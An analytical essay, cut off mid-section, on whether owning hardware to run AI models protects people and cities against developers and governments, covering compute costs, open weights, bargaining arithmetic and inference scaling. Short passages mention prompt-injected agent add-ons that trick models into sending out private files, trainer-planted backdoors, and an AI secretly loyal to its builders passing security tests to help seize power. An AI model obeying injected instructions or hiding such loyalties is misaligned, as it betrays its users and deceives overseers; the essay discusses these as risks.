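# Inference Compute versus Training Compute as Sources of Political Leverage

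## Training a model and running one

Training compute is the computing used to create an AI model. Inference compute, or running capacity, is the computing used to run the finished model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question. Training and inference happen at different times, and the hardware for them can belong to different people. For example, a company may train a model on chips it rents in one country, and a hospital in another country may run that model on its own server.

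Training a model takes far more hardware than running one, and this difference matters politically. Only a few organisations can train the most capable models, which could give them and the governments with authority over them a good deal of power over everyone else. People who worry about concentrated power in AI sometimes see widespread ownership of the hardware for running models as a protection.

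### What training does

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is meaningless at first. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of one), measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer then uses shorter stages of post-training to turn the raw model into, for example, an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some requests.

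As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) applies this rule to Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, and gets 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, would need about 640 years to do them. Ten thousand A100s could in theory finish in a little over three weeks. Real runs take longer because chips rarely reach their peak speed. Llama 3 70B is also well behind today's frontier models.

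Training a model efficiently on ten thousand chips requires them to exchange data quickly. Each chip handles a share of the text or part of the model, and at every step the chips must combine their corrections so that all of them continue from the same weights. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs*, a guide for users of Google's own AI chips, explains that a job no longer scales well once communication takes longer than computation. Chips added beyond that point are mostly idle. A frontier training cluster therefore depends on its network as much as on its chips, and ten thousand gaming computers in ten thousand homes are a poor substitute for one, although engineers are working to change that.

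### What happens when a model answers

Training produces a file of weights. To run the model, someone loads that file into the memory of one or more chips and sends in a prompt. In the first phase, prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results. In the second, decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, contrasts this with training, where the chips can work in parallel because the full text already exists.

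Memory becomes the bottleneck during decode. For each token the chip must read the weights from memory again, and as Patel and Singh explain, it uses each weight only once per read. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion weights, which occupies 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An A100 reads about 2,039 gigabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes about 7 milliseconds. A single user therefore gets at most about 145 tokens a second, which is still faster than anyone reads. At roughly two operations per weight per token, the same chip could in principle compute some 22,000 tokens a second, so serving one user leaves more than 99 percent of its computing capacity idle.

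A company that hosts a model for thousands of people can fill that idle time by serving many conversations with each reading of the weights. Someone who uses their own chip alone can't do this, so self-hosting tends to cost more per answer, though the higher cost doesn't prevent it. The host's advantage is limited because each conversation has its own store of intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text and which the chip must re-read for every token. Patel and Singh find that memory speed limits this part of the work however many users share the chip.

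A would-be owner needs enough memory to hold the weights and enough bandwidth to read them at a tolerable speed. Compression reduces both requirements, and Patel and Singh describe methods that store each weight in three or four bits instead of sixteen, with little loss of accuracy. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, which reduces the bandwidth needed, but all the weights still have to stay in memory. Engineers are now designing home machines around these constraints. *HyPAIC* (2026) proposes a personal computer for models with a trillion weights. Data centres often run prefill and decode on separate machines, while a home machine usually has to do both.

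Training Llama 3 70B took as much arithmetic as generating 45 trillion tokens with it, or 45 billion answers of a thousand tokens each, counting six operations per weight per token for training and two for running. All users together might ask that many questions, though no single household ever will. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) already attributes most AI computing to inference. Newer "reasoning" models need more computing to run because they generate long intermediate text before they answer.

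The chips that train models can also run them, and JAX's *How to Think About TPUs*, a technical guide to Google's chips, covers networking for training and inference together. The largest models do not fit in the memory of any single chip, so running them also takes several chips with fast links. A data centre full of such chips could switch between serving customers and training a model. Phones and laptops could not. Sastry and colleagues do not expect smartphone chips to suit either training or running the most powerful models. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, applies the distinction between training and running to countries. In TIME's summary, the "Compute North" has the most advanced chips, the "Compute South" has some older ones that can run AI systems but are not suited to training them, and "Compute Deserts" have none for hire.

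### Who holds the cluster, the weights and the running hardware

The cluster that trained a model, the model's weights, and the hardware that runs them can each have a different owner. The training cluster often belongs to someone other than the developer. Sastry and colleagues note that companies such as Google and Meta own their computing hardware, while most developers rent it from a cloud company, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

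The weights differ from the other two because they are information, so anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. A developer can keep the file private and sell only the use of the model (a closed model) or publish the file for download (an open-weight model). Open-weight developers usually withhold the training data and code, and some attach licence conditions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that a developer cannot close a model again after publishing it. Websites can take the file down, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

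The table sets out the common arrangements and who holds the practical controls in each.

| Arrangement | Who can switch it off | Who can change it | Who can watch its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, through an app or an API (a connection for other software) | The developer, or the company that runs the servers | The developer, for all users at once | The developer, and to some degree the server company |
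| Closed weights on a customer's cloud | The customer and the cloud company; the developer mainly by ending the contract | The developer makes new versions; the customer may decide whether to install them | The customer; the developer if the contract allows it |
| Open weights on rented chips | The user and the chip owner, though the user can take the weights elsewhere | The user | The user; the chip owner knows who rents and how much |
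| Open weights on owned chips | The user | The user | The user |
| Own training, on owned chips | The user | The user, from the ground up | The user |

Hosted access gives the developer all three controls, and some uses of them benefit users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot make users install one. The tools for monitoring and restricting use are also fairly mature. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules at the moment of use, and found that fifteen rest on technology that a major provider already runs commercially. This finding applies to commercial hosts, and mechanisms that depend on a platform lose their force when people run open weights locally.

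The arrangement in the second row is the hardest to characterize, and it was partly at issue in a 2026 court case. The US Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic replied in a filing, which Axios covered in *Anthropic* (2026), that once the Pentagon deploys a model, the company cannot see how it is used and has no "kill switch". The majority on the appeals court still sided with the government, finding it reasonable to fear that the company might manipulate the model's design so that it would not perform certain tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two positions are compatible because a developer may have no control over a delivered copy even though it was able to shape the model before delivery.

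That possibility also separates the last two rows of the table, which look almost identical. Someone who runs open weights on their own chips can switch the model off, alter it and keep their use of it private, just like someone who trained their own model. They can also fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own examples) for a small part of the original cost. But another organisation chose the original training data and the behaviour they start from, and that organisation decides whether to release a better model and on what terms.

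The table omits governments because they mostly act through the parties it lists. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators could work with a cloud company to shut down an offending system and identify who deployed it. This is simple when the machines are inside the country and belong to a few large firms, but much harder when they are abroad or spread across many private homes.

### Three kinds of leverage

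"Political leverage" can mean several things here, and ownership of hardware does not confer them all together.

One source of leverage is the power to withhold something others need. Chips suit this well because they are physical objects, a few firms make them, and two parties cannot hold the same chip at once. Sastry and colleagues contrast them with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can share without giving anything up. Whoever controls the large clusters can keep others from creating a frontier model, and whoever holds closed weights can cut off a customer. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this power over that model, but keeps it over the next one. A city with only a server room can withhold very little. Governments have also focused mostly on training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training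 exceeds 10^25 operations, and Ansari notes that it sets no comparable threshold for inference.

The city may gain the power to refuse. This power depends on what bargaining theory calls an outside option, which is what a party can still do if it turns a deal down. Countries that rely on third-party infrastructure lack this option and lose bargaining power over price and access, according to a Duke University post on sharing computing power with poorer countries. An organisation that can fall back on its own model can reject a price rise or a new condition, and the option may be useful even if the organisation never switches. Its usefulness depends on how much worse the fallback is and how quickly the organisation could move to it.

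The remaining sense is the ability to use a model without permission, for purposes that no developer or official has approved or even knows about. This requires neither a frontier model nor bargaining. Sastry and colleagues observe that a single copy of a model runs on relatively little computing power, so the machine running it is extremely difficult to find. That difficulty protects both a journalist sorting leaked documents under a hostile government and a criminal who has stripped out a model's safeguards, so people disagree about whether to welcome it.

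The question is how far being able to run models themselves protects people, firms and public bodies from the power of AI developers and governments while a few organisations still train the best ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralising power among the benefits of open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that only a few countries have the computing, energy and skilled people to develop frontier systems. These claims can both be right, but neither establishes how much protection remains. Arguments and calculations can estimate what the capacity to run models should be worth under given assumptions. Those assumptions can be checked against statistics on who owns the chips and against benchmark scores, which measure how far the models users could fall back on trail the frontier. Experiments that deliberately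 plant behaviour in a model test whether its trainer keeps some influence over it on someone else's machine, and engineering trials test whether training has to stay in a few places. Real disputes in which users lost a model or fought to keep it provide further evidence.

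## Arguments for and against running capacity as protection

A developer can't recall downloaded weights, so anyone with the hardware to run them keeps a working model even if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or falls out with the user's government. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be its user's property. He thinks they could determine whether people live alongside advanced AI as independent smallholders or as serfs of a few companies.

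The owner also gains privacy, since prompts to a hosted model go to another party's computer, where a court or ministry can demand them. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, runs his own models mainly for this reason. He warns against "normalizing feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI" in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026).

Running a model locally keeps conversations from its developer, but a careless owner may still expose private data to someone more dangerous. A useful AI agent searches the web and reads email, and both can leak data. Buterin keeps a copy of Wikipedia on his disk so that fewer of his questions reach a search engine. He also wrote a program that holds any message to another person until he approves it, because a malicious email could trick the model into sending out private files. Security researchers he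 quotes found malicious instructions in roughly 15 percent of the add-ons they had seen for OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a broader economic case in *The Intelligence Curse*. The curse is the danger that states and companies lose their incentive to care about people once AI does the work that people used to do. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely enough that people hold "owned rather than borrowed power", and they hope every home will eventually have a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models), much as computers went from unaffordable to ordinary. They concede that good GPUs are still very expensive and that data centres answer questions more cheaply. Until prices fall, they suggest confidential computing, in which the hardware lets customers check that their data stays private in someone else's data centre. Buterin advises people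 who can't afford a high-end laptop to buy one machine with a group of friends and connect to it remotely.

A home GPU protects its owner's use of AI better than it protects their income. If a data centre can do the same job for less, few customers will pay a household to do it. Drago and Laine respond that people should feed their local knowledge and personal taste into models they have fine-tuned themselves, which a distant company can't easily copy. That might work for a while, but they say it won't last forever.

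### What the option to refuse is worth

A city government that uses a hosted frontier model for its paperwork might value a year of access at 100. An open model on the city's own server would do the work less well, providing a value of 80, and would cost 10 to run. The city would therefore have 70 if it left the supplier. It will reject any offer that leaves it with less, so the supplier can extract at most 30. A city without a server gets nothing if it leaves, so the supplier can extract up to 100.

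A supplier could extract the city's data instead of money, and a government with authority over the supplier could make it demand a political concession. Suppose the supplier charges 20, so that the city keeps 80. If the supplier cut off the service, the city would lose 10 if it has a server and 80 if it has none, so the threat of a cutoff is eight times as strong against a city without a server.

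In general, the most a supplier can extract is the value of hosted access minus the value the customer would keep if it left. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Value of hosted access | What the city keeps if it walks away | Most the supplier can extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| No server | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Server with a current open model | 100 | 80 − 10 = 70 | 30 |
| Same server, but moving the work takes half a year | 100 | 35 in the first year | 65 |
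| Same server and model, hosted model now twice as useful | 200 | 70 | 130 |
| As in the row above, and the old model has lost half its value | 200 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 170 |

In the fourth row, the supplier can extract more from the city than it could in the first row, where the city had no server. The city is still no worse off than before, because it can walk away with 70. An outside option guarantees its owner a minimum but gives no claim on later gains.

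The supplier rarely gets the maximum, because it has rivals. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, draws on the theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a monopolist tends to behave competitively when its customers have a cheap and credible alternative. The possibility that customers might leave is enough to hold prices down. Alderson admits that the fit is loose. The theory assumes that a newcomer can enter the market with almost no unrecoverable costs, but training a frontier model involves very large ones.

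Alderson also reports that dozens of companies will host open-weight models, generally at less than a tenth of the frontier models' price per token. A city worried only about prices doesn't need to buy the server, because it can threaten to switch to one of these hosts. Much of the economic protection that people attribute to owning hardware therefore comes from the public weights. Owning hardware adds protection mainly when all the hosts might refuse service at once, for instance under sanctions or a government order, or when the city can't let any outsider see its data.

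Drago and Laine also value open weights because open models can lower prices. They worry about a period when an AI system that can mostly replace a skilled worker costs about $20,000 a year. A company would pay that to save a salary, but few individuals could afford it. Cheap open models would keep such a period short.

An outside option also loses value if leaving is slow, as in the table's third row. The model may be the easiest part to replace. Tim O'Reilly argues in *Why open source matters for AI* that as models become interchangeable, competition moves to context, the data and tools a model can reach. A city whose records are all in one supplier's product would be stuck with that supplier even if it had excellent model weights on its own server. O'Reilly recommends open standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created to let any application connect to any data source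 without custom work. Buterin found it fairly easy to switch models in existing software. He could generally make programs written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models use the model on his own laptop instead, and he tested this with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

### Wider access and a lasting lead

The example took the 80 and the 100 as given. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how such a gap changes over time. It expresses an AI model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h is the number of operations the money buys, and f_a is the performance those operations produce. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions rise over time.

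Reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, so more organisations can reach it (the access effect). A given sum of money also buys better performance each year, which helps everyone, including the organisations already ahead (the performance effect).

The access effect has been very large. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. Pilz and colleagues also cite separate estimates for the two causes. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for image classification every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost about every six and a half months, close to the observed fall. Language models also became cheaper to train. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train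 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

The performance effect explains why this need not close the gap. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. The investor is the first to train a model with a new ability, Capability X, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the individual has Capability X, the investor's models can do much more. In practice, the leaders have also raised their spending faster than anyone else. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3.

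All of this concerns who can train a model. The basic framework assumes that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop that assumption, since a large investor can publish its model's weights, which lets individuals use the model without paying to train it. Similar effects apply to running models, because better chips and more compact models let the same laptop do more each year, but the owner of a data centre benefits from them too.

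A constant lag in months can hide a growing disadvantage if AI progress accelerates. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially, the existing ratios of power stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead, and a sudden leap by one party would be worse still. Suppose the best open model trails the best closed one by six months. If capability doubles every six months, the open model has half the capability of the closed one. If the doubling time shrinks to three months, it has a quarter.

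The lead matters much less where a task has a performance ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so there is almost no room for a better model to improve, and the followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues point out that a ceiling can also be practical. A voice-controlled device that understands a fixed list of commands gains nothing from a model that knows rarer words. Returns that shrink quickly as spending rises would have much the same effect.

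MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) suggests that access to AI may become more democratic, even though the gap between costly and modest systems now seems to point the other way. Thompson describes two possibilities in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. If only big models have advanced abilities, AI becomes a natural monopoly dominated by a few companies or countries. If small models have them too, the technology spreads widely, giving better tools to both poorer countries and cybercriminals.

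### When an opponent also has AI

So far nobody has tried to stop the city from getting its job done. Much of politics involves opponents, and then the owner's strength relative to theirs matters. Suppose each side of a dispute uses AI, and its effort equals its computing multiplied by the quality of its model. An owner with 1 percent of the computing and a model 80 percent as good as the opponent's contributes 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The opponent contributes 99 × 1 = 99. The owner's share of the total is 0.8 / 99.8, or about 0.8 percent. A model as good as the opponent's would raise this only to 1 percent. In a contest like this, the owner's main problem is the shortage of hardware.

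The disadvantage of supplying 0.8 percent of the effort depends on the contest. Economists often raise each side's effort to a power r, then set its chance of winning equal to its share of the resulting total. With r = 1, the holder wins 0.8 percent of the time. With r = 2, where superior effort is more decisive, the chance falls to about 1 in 15,000. With r = 0.5, where returns to extra effort diminish quickly, it rises to about 8 percent.

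Drago and Laine address this objection in a footnote, where they ask whether cheap, powerful AI would help anyone if richer incumbents could buy something still more powerful. They answer that it depends on whether the returns to intelligence increase or decrease. Returns are high in quantitative finance and in races, such as the race to make a scientific discovery first. They are limited where success depends on having a particular piece of information, on moving physical objects, or on a system too chaotic to predict. Drago and Laine know of no general argument for either side. They are right that nobody has settled the question, but it is a large one to leave open for a proposal that counts on AI in every home.

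A more practical reply is that a powerful opponent rarely uses all its computing in one dispute. A company with 99 percent of the computing needs nearly all of it for customers and research. If it commits a thousandth of its hardware to a quarrel with one tenant or one town, it uses 0.099 percent of all computing against the holder's 0.8 percent, so the holder has 89 percent of the computing used by the two sides. Running capacity therefore helps most in ordinary disputes that the stronger side doesn't care much about, and less against a government fighting for its survival, which would commit far more.

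Ordinary owners could also combine their computing. If together they had 30 percent of it, and their models were 80 percent as good, they would hold about a quarter of total capacity after adjusting for model quality. That would make them a serious opposition if they acted together, but thousands of people putting separate questions to separate machines are not acting together. Owners can get better answers from a weak model by using more computing on each one (inference scaling), but their opponent can do the same with far more hardware.

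The stronger side doesn't always win. Pilz and colleagues note that attack is easier than defence in some fields. A highly capable protein-structure model might still fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. This gives weak parties some hope, but it is also a reason to fear them, and it partly explains why some governments dislike open weights. In other fields, the stronger side can defend itself through quantity. Even where models have reached a performance ceiling, a large investor could run more copies of its model, or faster ones.

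Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the most serious contest, an attempt to seize a state, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). One of their main worries is that a few leaders could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as strategic planning, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. A citizen whose laptop runs last year's model would have very little defence against those abilities. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their frontier systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has them alone. Those parties would need access to the best models, but they could run them on somebody else's hardware.

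### Fixed needs and relative needs

A need is fixed if a certain level of capability meets it, however good other people's models are, and relative if the owner can meet it only by keeping up with someone else. Raffel, in *Small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, expects local models to become "good enough" to help with most tasks soon, whether the gap to the frontier grows or shrinks. This argument is strong for fixed needs but not for relative ones, because meeting those depends on the size of the gap.

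Buterin draws a similar line from experience. Laptops already handle what he calls bounded tasks well, such as transcription, translation, summaries and spelling. Other work always benefits from more intelligence, and his main example is programming. The local model he used, Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights, ran at 90 tokens a second on his fastest laptop. It wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake on the first attempt, but failed repeatedly at an unusual piece of cryptographic code. Buterin then gave the problem to Claude, a closed model, which solved it on the first attempt. His second category therefore includes tasks with no opponent. A fixed need can still be too demanding for a local model, but better local models will eventually meet it.

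Legal advice mostly looks like a fixed need. A tenant who wants to check whether an eviction notice gives the legally required warning needs a model that answers housing law questions accurately, and a better model in the landlord's office doesn't change the law. But if the case goes to court, how good a model the tenant needs depends partly on the landlord's model. Pilz and colleagues list law among zero-sum fields because the aim in court is to defeat the other side's argument. The tenant's model may find four good arguments while the landlord's finds the same four and the answers to them.

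Organising also involves both routine tasks and a contest with an opponent. A local model can translate a leaflet, draft a rota and summarise the minutes of a meeting, and it will do these jobs equally well next year. Hiding the organisers from a government that uses AI to look for them is a contest, because last year's methods may fail against this year's surveillance. The local model still has one lasting advantage in that contest, since the organisers' drafts never reach a host that the government could order to hand them over.

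Owning running capacity perhaps helps most with checking official claims. If a ministry says that a budget raises spending on schools after inflation, anyone with the published tables and a competent model can redo the sum, and a stronger model in the ministry can't change the correct answer. But the ministry's model could produce misleading claims faster than people can check them, and a model doesn't help the public if the ministry withholds the tables. The checker also needs a reliable model. Buterin mentions that his local model put the walk from Paris to Rome and back at 312.5 kilometres, when the distance is 2,768.

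### If new weights stop coming

If developers stopped publishing weights, downloaded models would still work, but the city in the earlier example would move down the table from an exposure of 30 to 130 or worse. Many large companies say they support open weights, and more than a hundred signed an open letter of support in 2026, but the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish their next model.

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi complains that the debate sometimes ignores money. Open-source software thrives on volunteer labour. A programmer can improve a text editor in the evenings, but a frontier training run needs a cluster that no group of volunteers owns, so the history of open-source software is weak evidence that open models will keep pace.

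The loss is smaller for fixed needs. A tenant's model could still interpret an eviction notice. Its legal information would slowly go out of date, but the owner could supply new statutes as text or fine-tune the model on them. The loss would affect relative needs almost at once, because opponents with hosted access would keep getting better models.

The access effect also makes a permanent loss of usable open models unlikely, though owners could still end up several years behind. If the cost of training to a fixed standard halves every seven months, roughly the rate that Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 implies, then a model that cost $100 million to train costs about $100,000 six years later. A consortium of cities or universities could afford to train it well before then. The model would be old, but still good enough for a fixed need. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that past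 rates continue and that everyone benefits from them equally, while Pilz and colleagues report that leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods. A consortium would also have to find the data and skilled staff.

### What a state can do to a machine

A government can seize a computer, cut off its electricity or jail its owner, and having a model's weights prevents none of this. Hardware also wears out, so a state that controls chip imports could wait for it to fail. This objection is clearly right when a determined government has one known target. It is particularly strong for a city or a company, whose server room can be traced through its address and electricity bills.

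Private ownership mostly makes repression slower and more visible. One order to a few hosting companies can cut off a whole population in an afternoon, whereas the police would have to find and search a million homes to stop a million local models. If each search took ten officer-hours, a million searches would occupy about 5,500 officers for a year. But a government wouldn't need to search every home, because a few well-publicised arrests could persuade most owners to delete their models. Private ownership would then protect only people willing to risk arrest.

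The law may therefore matter more than the hardware. Alexander predicts that governments will tolerate open weights until the first AI-assisted disaster, then panic and ban them. He is neutral on open weights himself and opposes spending political effort on banning them in advance. Drago and Laine also expect a disaster to bring centralised control. They conclude that anyone who wants AI to stay widely distributed should first build defences against its misuse, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and rewriting insecure software, so that governments have less reason to restrict it.

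A proposal by the campaign group PauseAI shows how far such control might reach. It calls for a global authority that could decide when anyone may train a model with more than a billion weights, and when anyone may deploy a general-purpose model at all. The model on Buterin's laptop has 35 billion weights. Drago and Laine object that such a body would be a single point of failure, a danger that PauseAI concedes. Supporters of control can reply that a laptop able to help with a pandemic weapon would also be a disaster for liberty. The two sides disagree mainly about whether defences can arrive in time.

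### Running a model that someone else trained

A model running on its owner's machine still behaves as its trainer shaped it. It may avoid certain political subjects or favour one version of history, and the owner may never notice. Buterin's list of threats includes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trainer builds in to appear only under a chosen condition. Owners can rarely search the training data for them because developers usually withhold it. *AI-Enabled Coups* raises the same danger for states, where an AI system secretly loyal to the head of the project that built it could pass its security tests and later help to seize power.

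Hosted access has this problem as well. A downloaded copy at least stays the same, so its owner and thousands of strangers can test it for years and compare results. An owner can also put the same question to models from trainers with different interests. A Chinese company and an American one are unlikely to slant an answer about Taiwan in the same direction. Artzi makes the related argument that a variety of open models may keep thinking from narrowing to a single mode and may reduce the concentration of power. Variety helps only if the trainers are independent, and it helps less if their models all learned from the same few systems.

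Fine-tuning gives the owner some control over how the model behaves. Drago and Laine want it to be easy enough for small businesses and individuals to do. They argue that most work on making AI follow human values aims at a vague general notion of those values, or in practice at a company's statement of them, while people need models that act on their own behalf. But the owner is fine-tuning a model that someone else trained, and fine-tuning may not remove behaviour the owner doesn't know about.

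These writers disagree more about who should train models than about who should run them. Drago and Laine want training to spread too, and point to Prime Intellect, a company that organises training across scattered hardware. Buterin hopes that many groups will maintain open models for spotting scams, each with its own principles, but he relies on a large Chinese company, Alibaba, for his general-purpose model. He would like his local model to manage each task and call a stronger remote model only when necessary, sharing as little information about him as possible.

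Pilz and colleagues assume that a few large investors will keep training the frontier models. They want governments to oversee these investors closely, which they consider practical because there are so few. Governments could require tests for dangerous abilities before a model spreads and use the delay to prepare defences. An owner of running capacity values the fact that a released model cannot be recalled, but on this view it is a loss of control. Drago and Laine want to disperse power over AI, and they would answer that this oversight concentrates it in whoever oversees the trainers.

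Alexander changed his mind about openness because of the difference between running a model and training one. In 2016 he objected to OpenAI's plan to make its work open because he assumed that advanced AI would consist of clever algorithms and that anyone who had them could become a frontier laboratory. He finds open weights less frightening because people can use a model but can't improve on it. That limit reassures people worried about misuse, but it also means that the owner of a home GPU still has to wait for somebody else to train the next model.

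## How far extra computing at run time makes up for a weaker model

While waiting for the next model, an owner can get more out of the current one by letting it work longer on each task. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make fifty attempts and let the owner keep the best. If this inference scaling were cheap and worked for every task, it would hardly matter who trains the best models, because anyone with enough chips could get the same results from a weaker one.

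Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at the University of Oxford, gives a rule of thumb for the exchange rate in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Using ten times the normal computing on a task improves the result about as much as five times as much pre-training would have (10^0.7 ≈ 5). Suppose an owner's model had a tenth of the training compute of a rival's. To catch up, the owner needs x extra orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of computing at run time, where 0.7x = 1. That makes x about 1.43, so the owner needs about 27 times the normal computing for each task (10^1.43 ≈ 27). If both sides have the same hardware and their models use the same amount of computing per token, the owner completes about one task for every 27 the rival completes to the same standard.

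Ord's figure of 0.7 is a rough middle value drawn from a 2021 study of board games and a 2023 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which together suggest that ten times more inference compute improves a model as much as 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude more pre-training compute. The table shows how much the results vary across that range.

| Shortfall in training compute | Extra computing per task at 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 1 |
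|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100 times | 27 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 10,000 times | 720 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 19,000 times | 1,000 times |

The figure of 27 may also be too high, because a model with less training is usually smaller and so needs less computing to run. Under the standard recipe, which Ord describes in an appendix, a developer with ten times more training compute uses about 3.2 times more weights and 3.2 times more text. The weaker model then needs 3.2 times less computing per token, and the hardware penalty falls from 27 to between 8 and 9. But developers no longer follow that recipe closely. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models get up to 100 times more training than they would under the recipe for their size, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run.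 If the rival used its extra training compute for more text rather than a larger model, the penalty stays near 27.

A small owner has one advantage, which is that it has few questions to answer. A company that answers billions of them can't afford a hundred times more computing for each. Ord points out that someone with a single question could have the model write trillions of tokens before the computing used became comparable to that used in training. A laptop that normally spends a minute on an answer could work on it overnight instead. Eight hours is 480 times longer, which the rule equates to about 75 times more pre-training, though the rule may not hold that far.

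The cost of making up for a weaker model also falls over time. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite an estimate that the cost per unit of inference fell by 90 percent in 18 months. At that rate, after a little over two years, 27 times as much computing would cost what the original amount did. Prices per token overstate the fall, because newer models write more tokens per task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) corrects for this by measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark, and generally finds slower declines than earlier estimates did. Cheaper inference helps an owner with a fixed need, but it doesn't help much against a rival who pays the lower price too.

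### Plateaus and answers that nobody can check

Ord doesn't expect the rule to hold indefinitely. In a later version for the research organisation GovAI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he writes that gains from extra run-time computing often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Someone who gave a model of GPT-4's generation 100,000 times its normal computing might waste most of it. Better techniques are extending the range over which extra computing helps. OpenAI showed its reasoning model o3 making use of 10,000 times more computing than the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Still, most of the bottom row of the table probably doesn't hold for an owner with an ordinary open model.

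The returns from extra computing shrink even before the plateau. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues model reasoning mathematically as a search through a network of skills. Their model reproduces an earlier experimental finding that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of computing. If a model scores 40 percent on a test with one unit of computing and 50 percent with ten, it would need a hundred units to reach 60 percent.

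How far extra attempts make up for a weaker model depends largely on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. If a model solves a problem once in twenty attempts, 27 attempts give it a 75 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^27), which a reliable checker can then pick out. Without a checker, the owner could accept the most frequent answer, which works if the right answer is the most frequent one. But if the model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 percent of the time, more attempts make the owner more likely to choose the wrong one. Programmers can test code and software can verify formal proofs, but a city that wants advice on reforming its pensions may not learn for twenty years whether the advice was good.

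Checking matters even more on long tasks. On a 30-step job, a stronger model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes the whole job 74 percent of the time, while a weaker model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes it about once in 800 attempts. If the owner can check only the final result, the weaker model needs about 1,100 attempts for a 75 percent chance of success. If the owner can check every step and allow up to three tries at each, the weaker model succeeds 79 percent of the time and uses only about a quarter more computing than a single attempt. How far apart the two models are in practice therefore depends on whether the job's steps can be checked.

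A model also has to learn in training how to use extra time. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares o3 with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Both predicted text about equally well after pre-training, but GPT-4o has a capability score of 127 and o3 has one of 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to success. An owner can't get that gain by running GPT-4o for longer. How far extra computing at run time can replace training therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, so hardware alone is unlikely to give an owner independence.

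Epoch AI finds that progress on benchmarks sped up at around the time developers began to use more inference, more reinforcement learning and models that reason in text. These changes came too close together to separate their effects. But one measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. This is weak evidence that some of the recent gains depend on models having room to try things and check them.

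### Who pays for the thinking

Ord describes two ways developers could use growing amounts of inference, with different consequences for people who run their own models.

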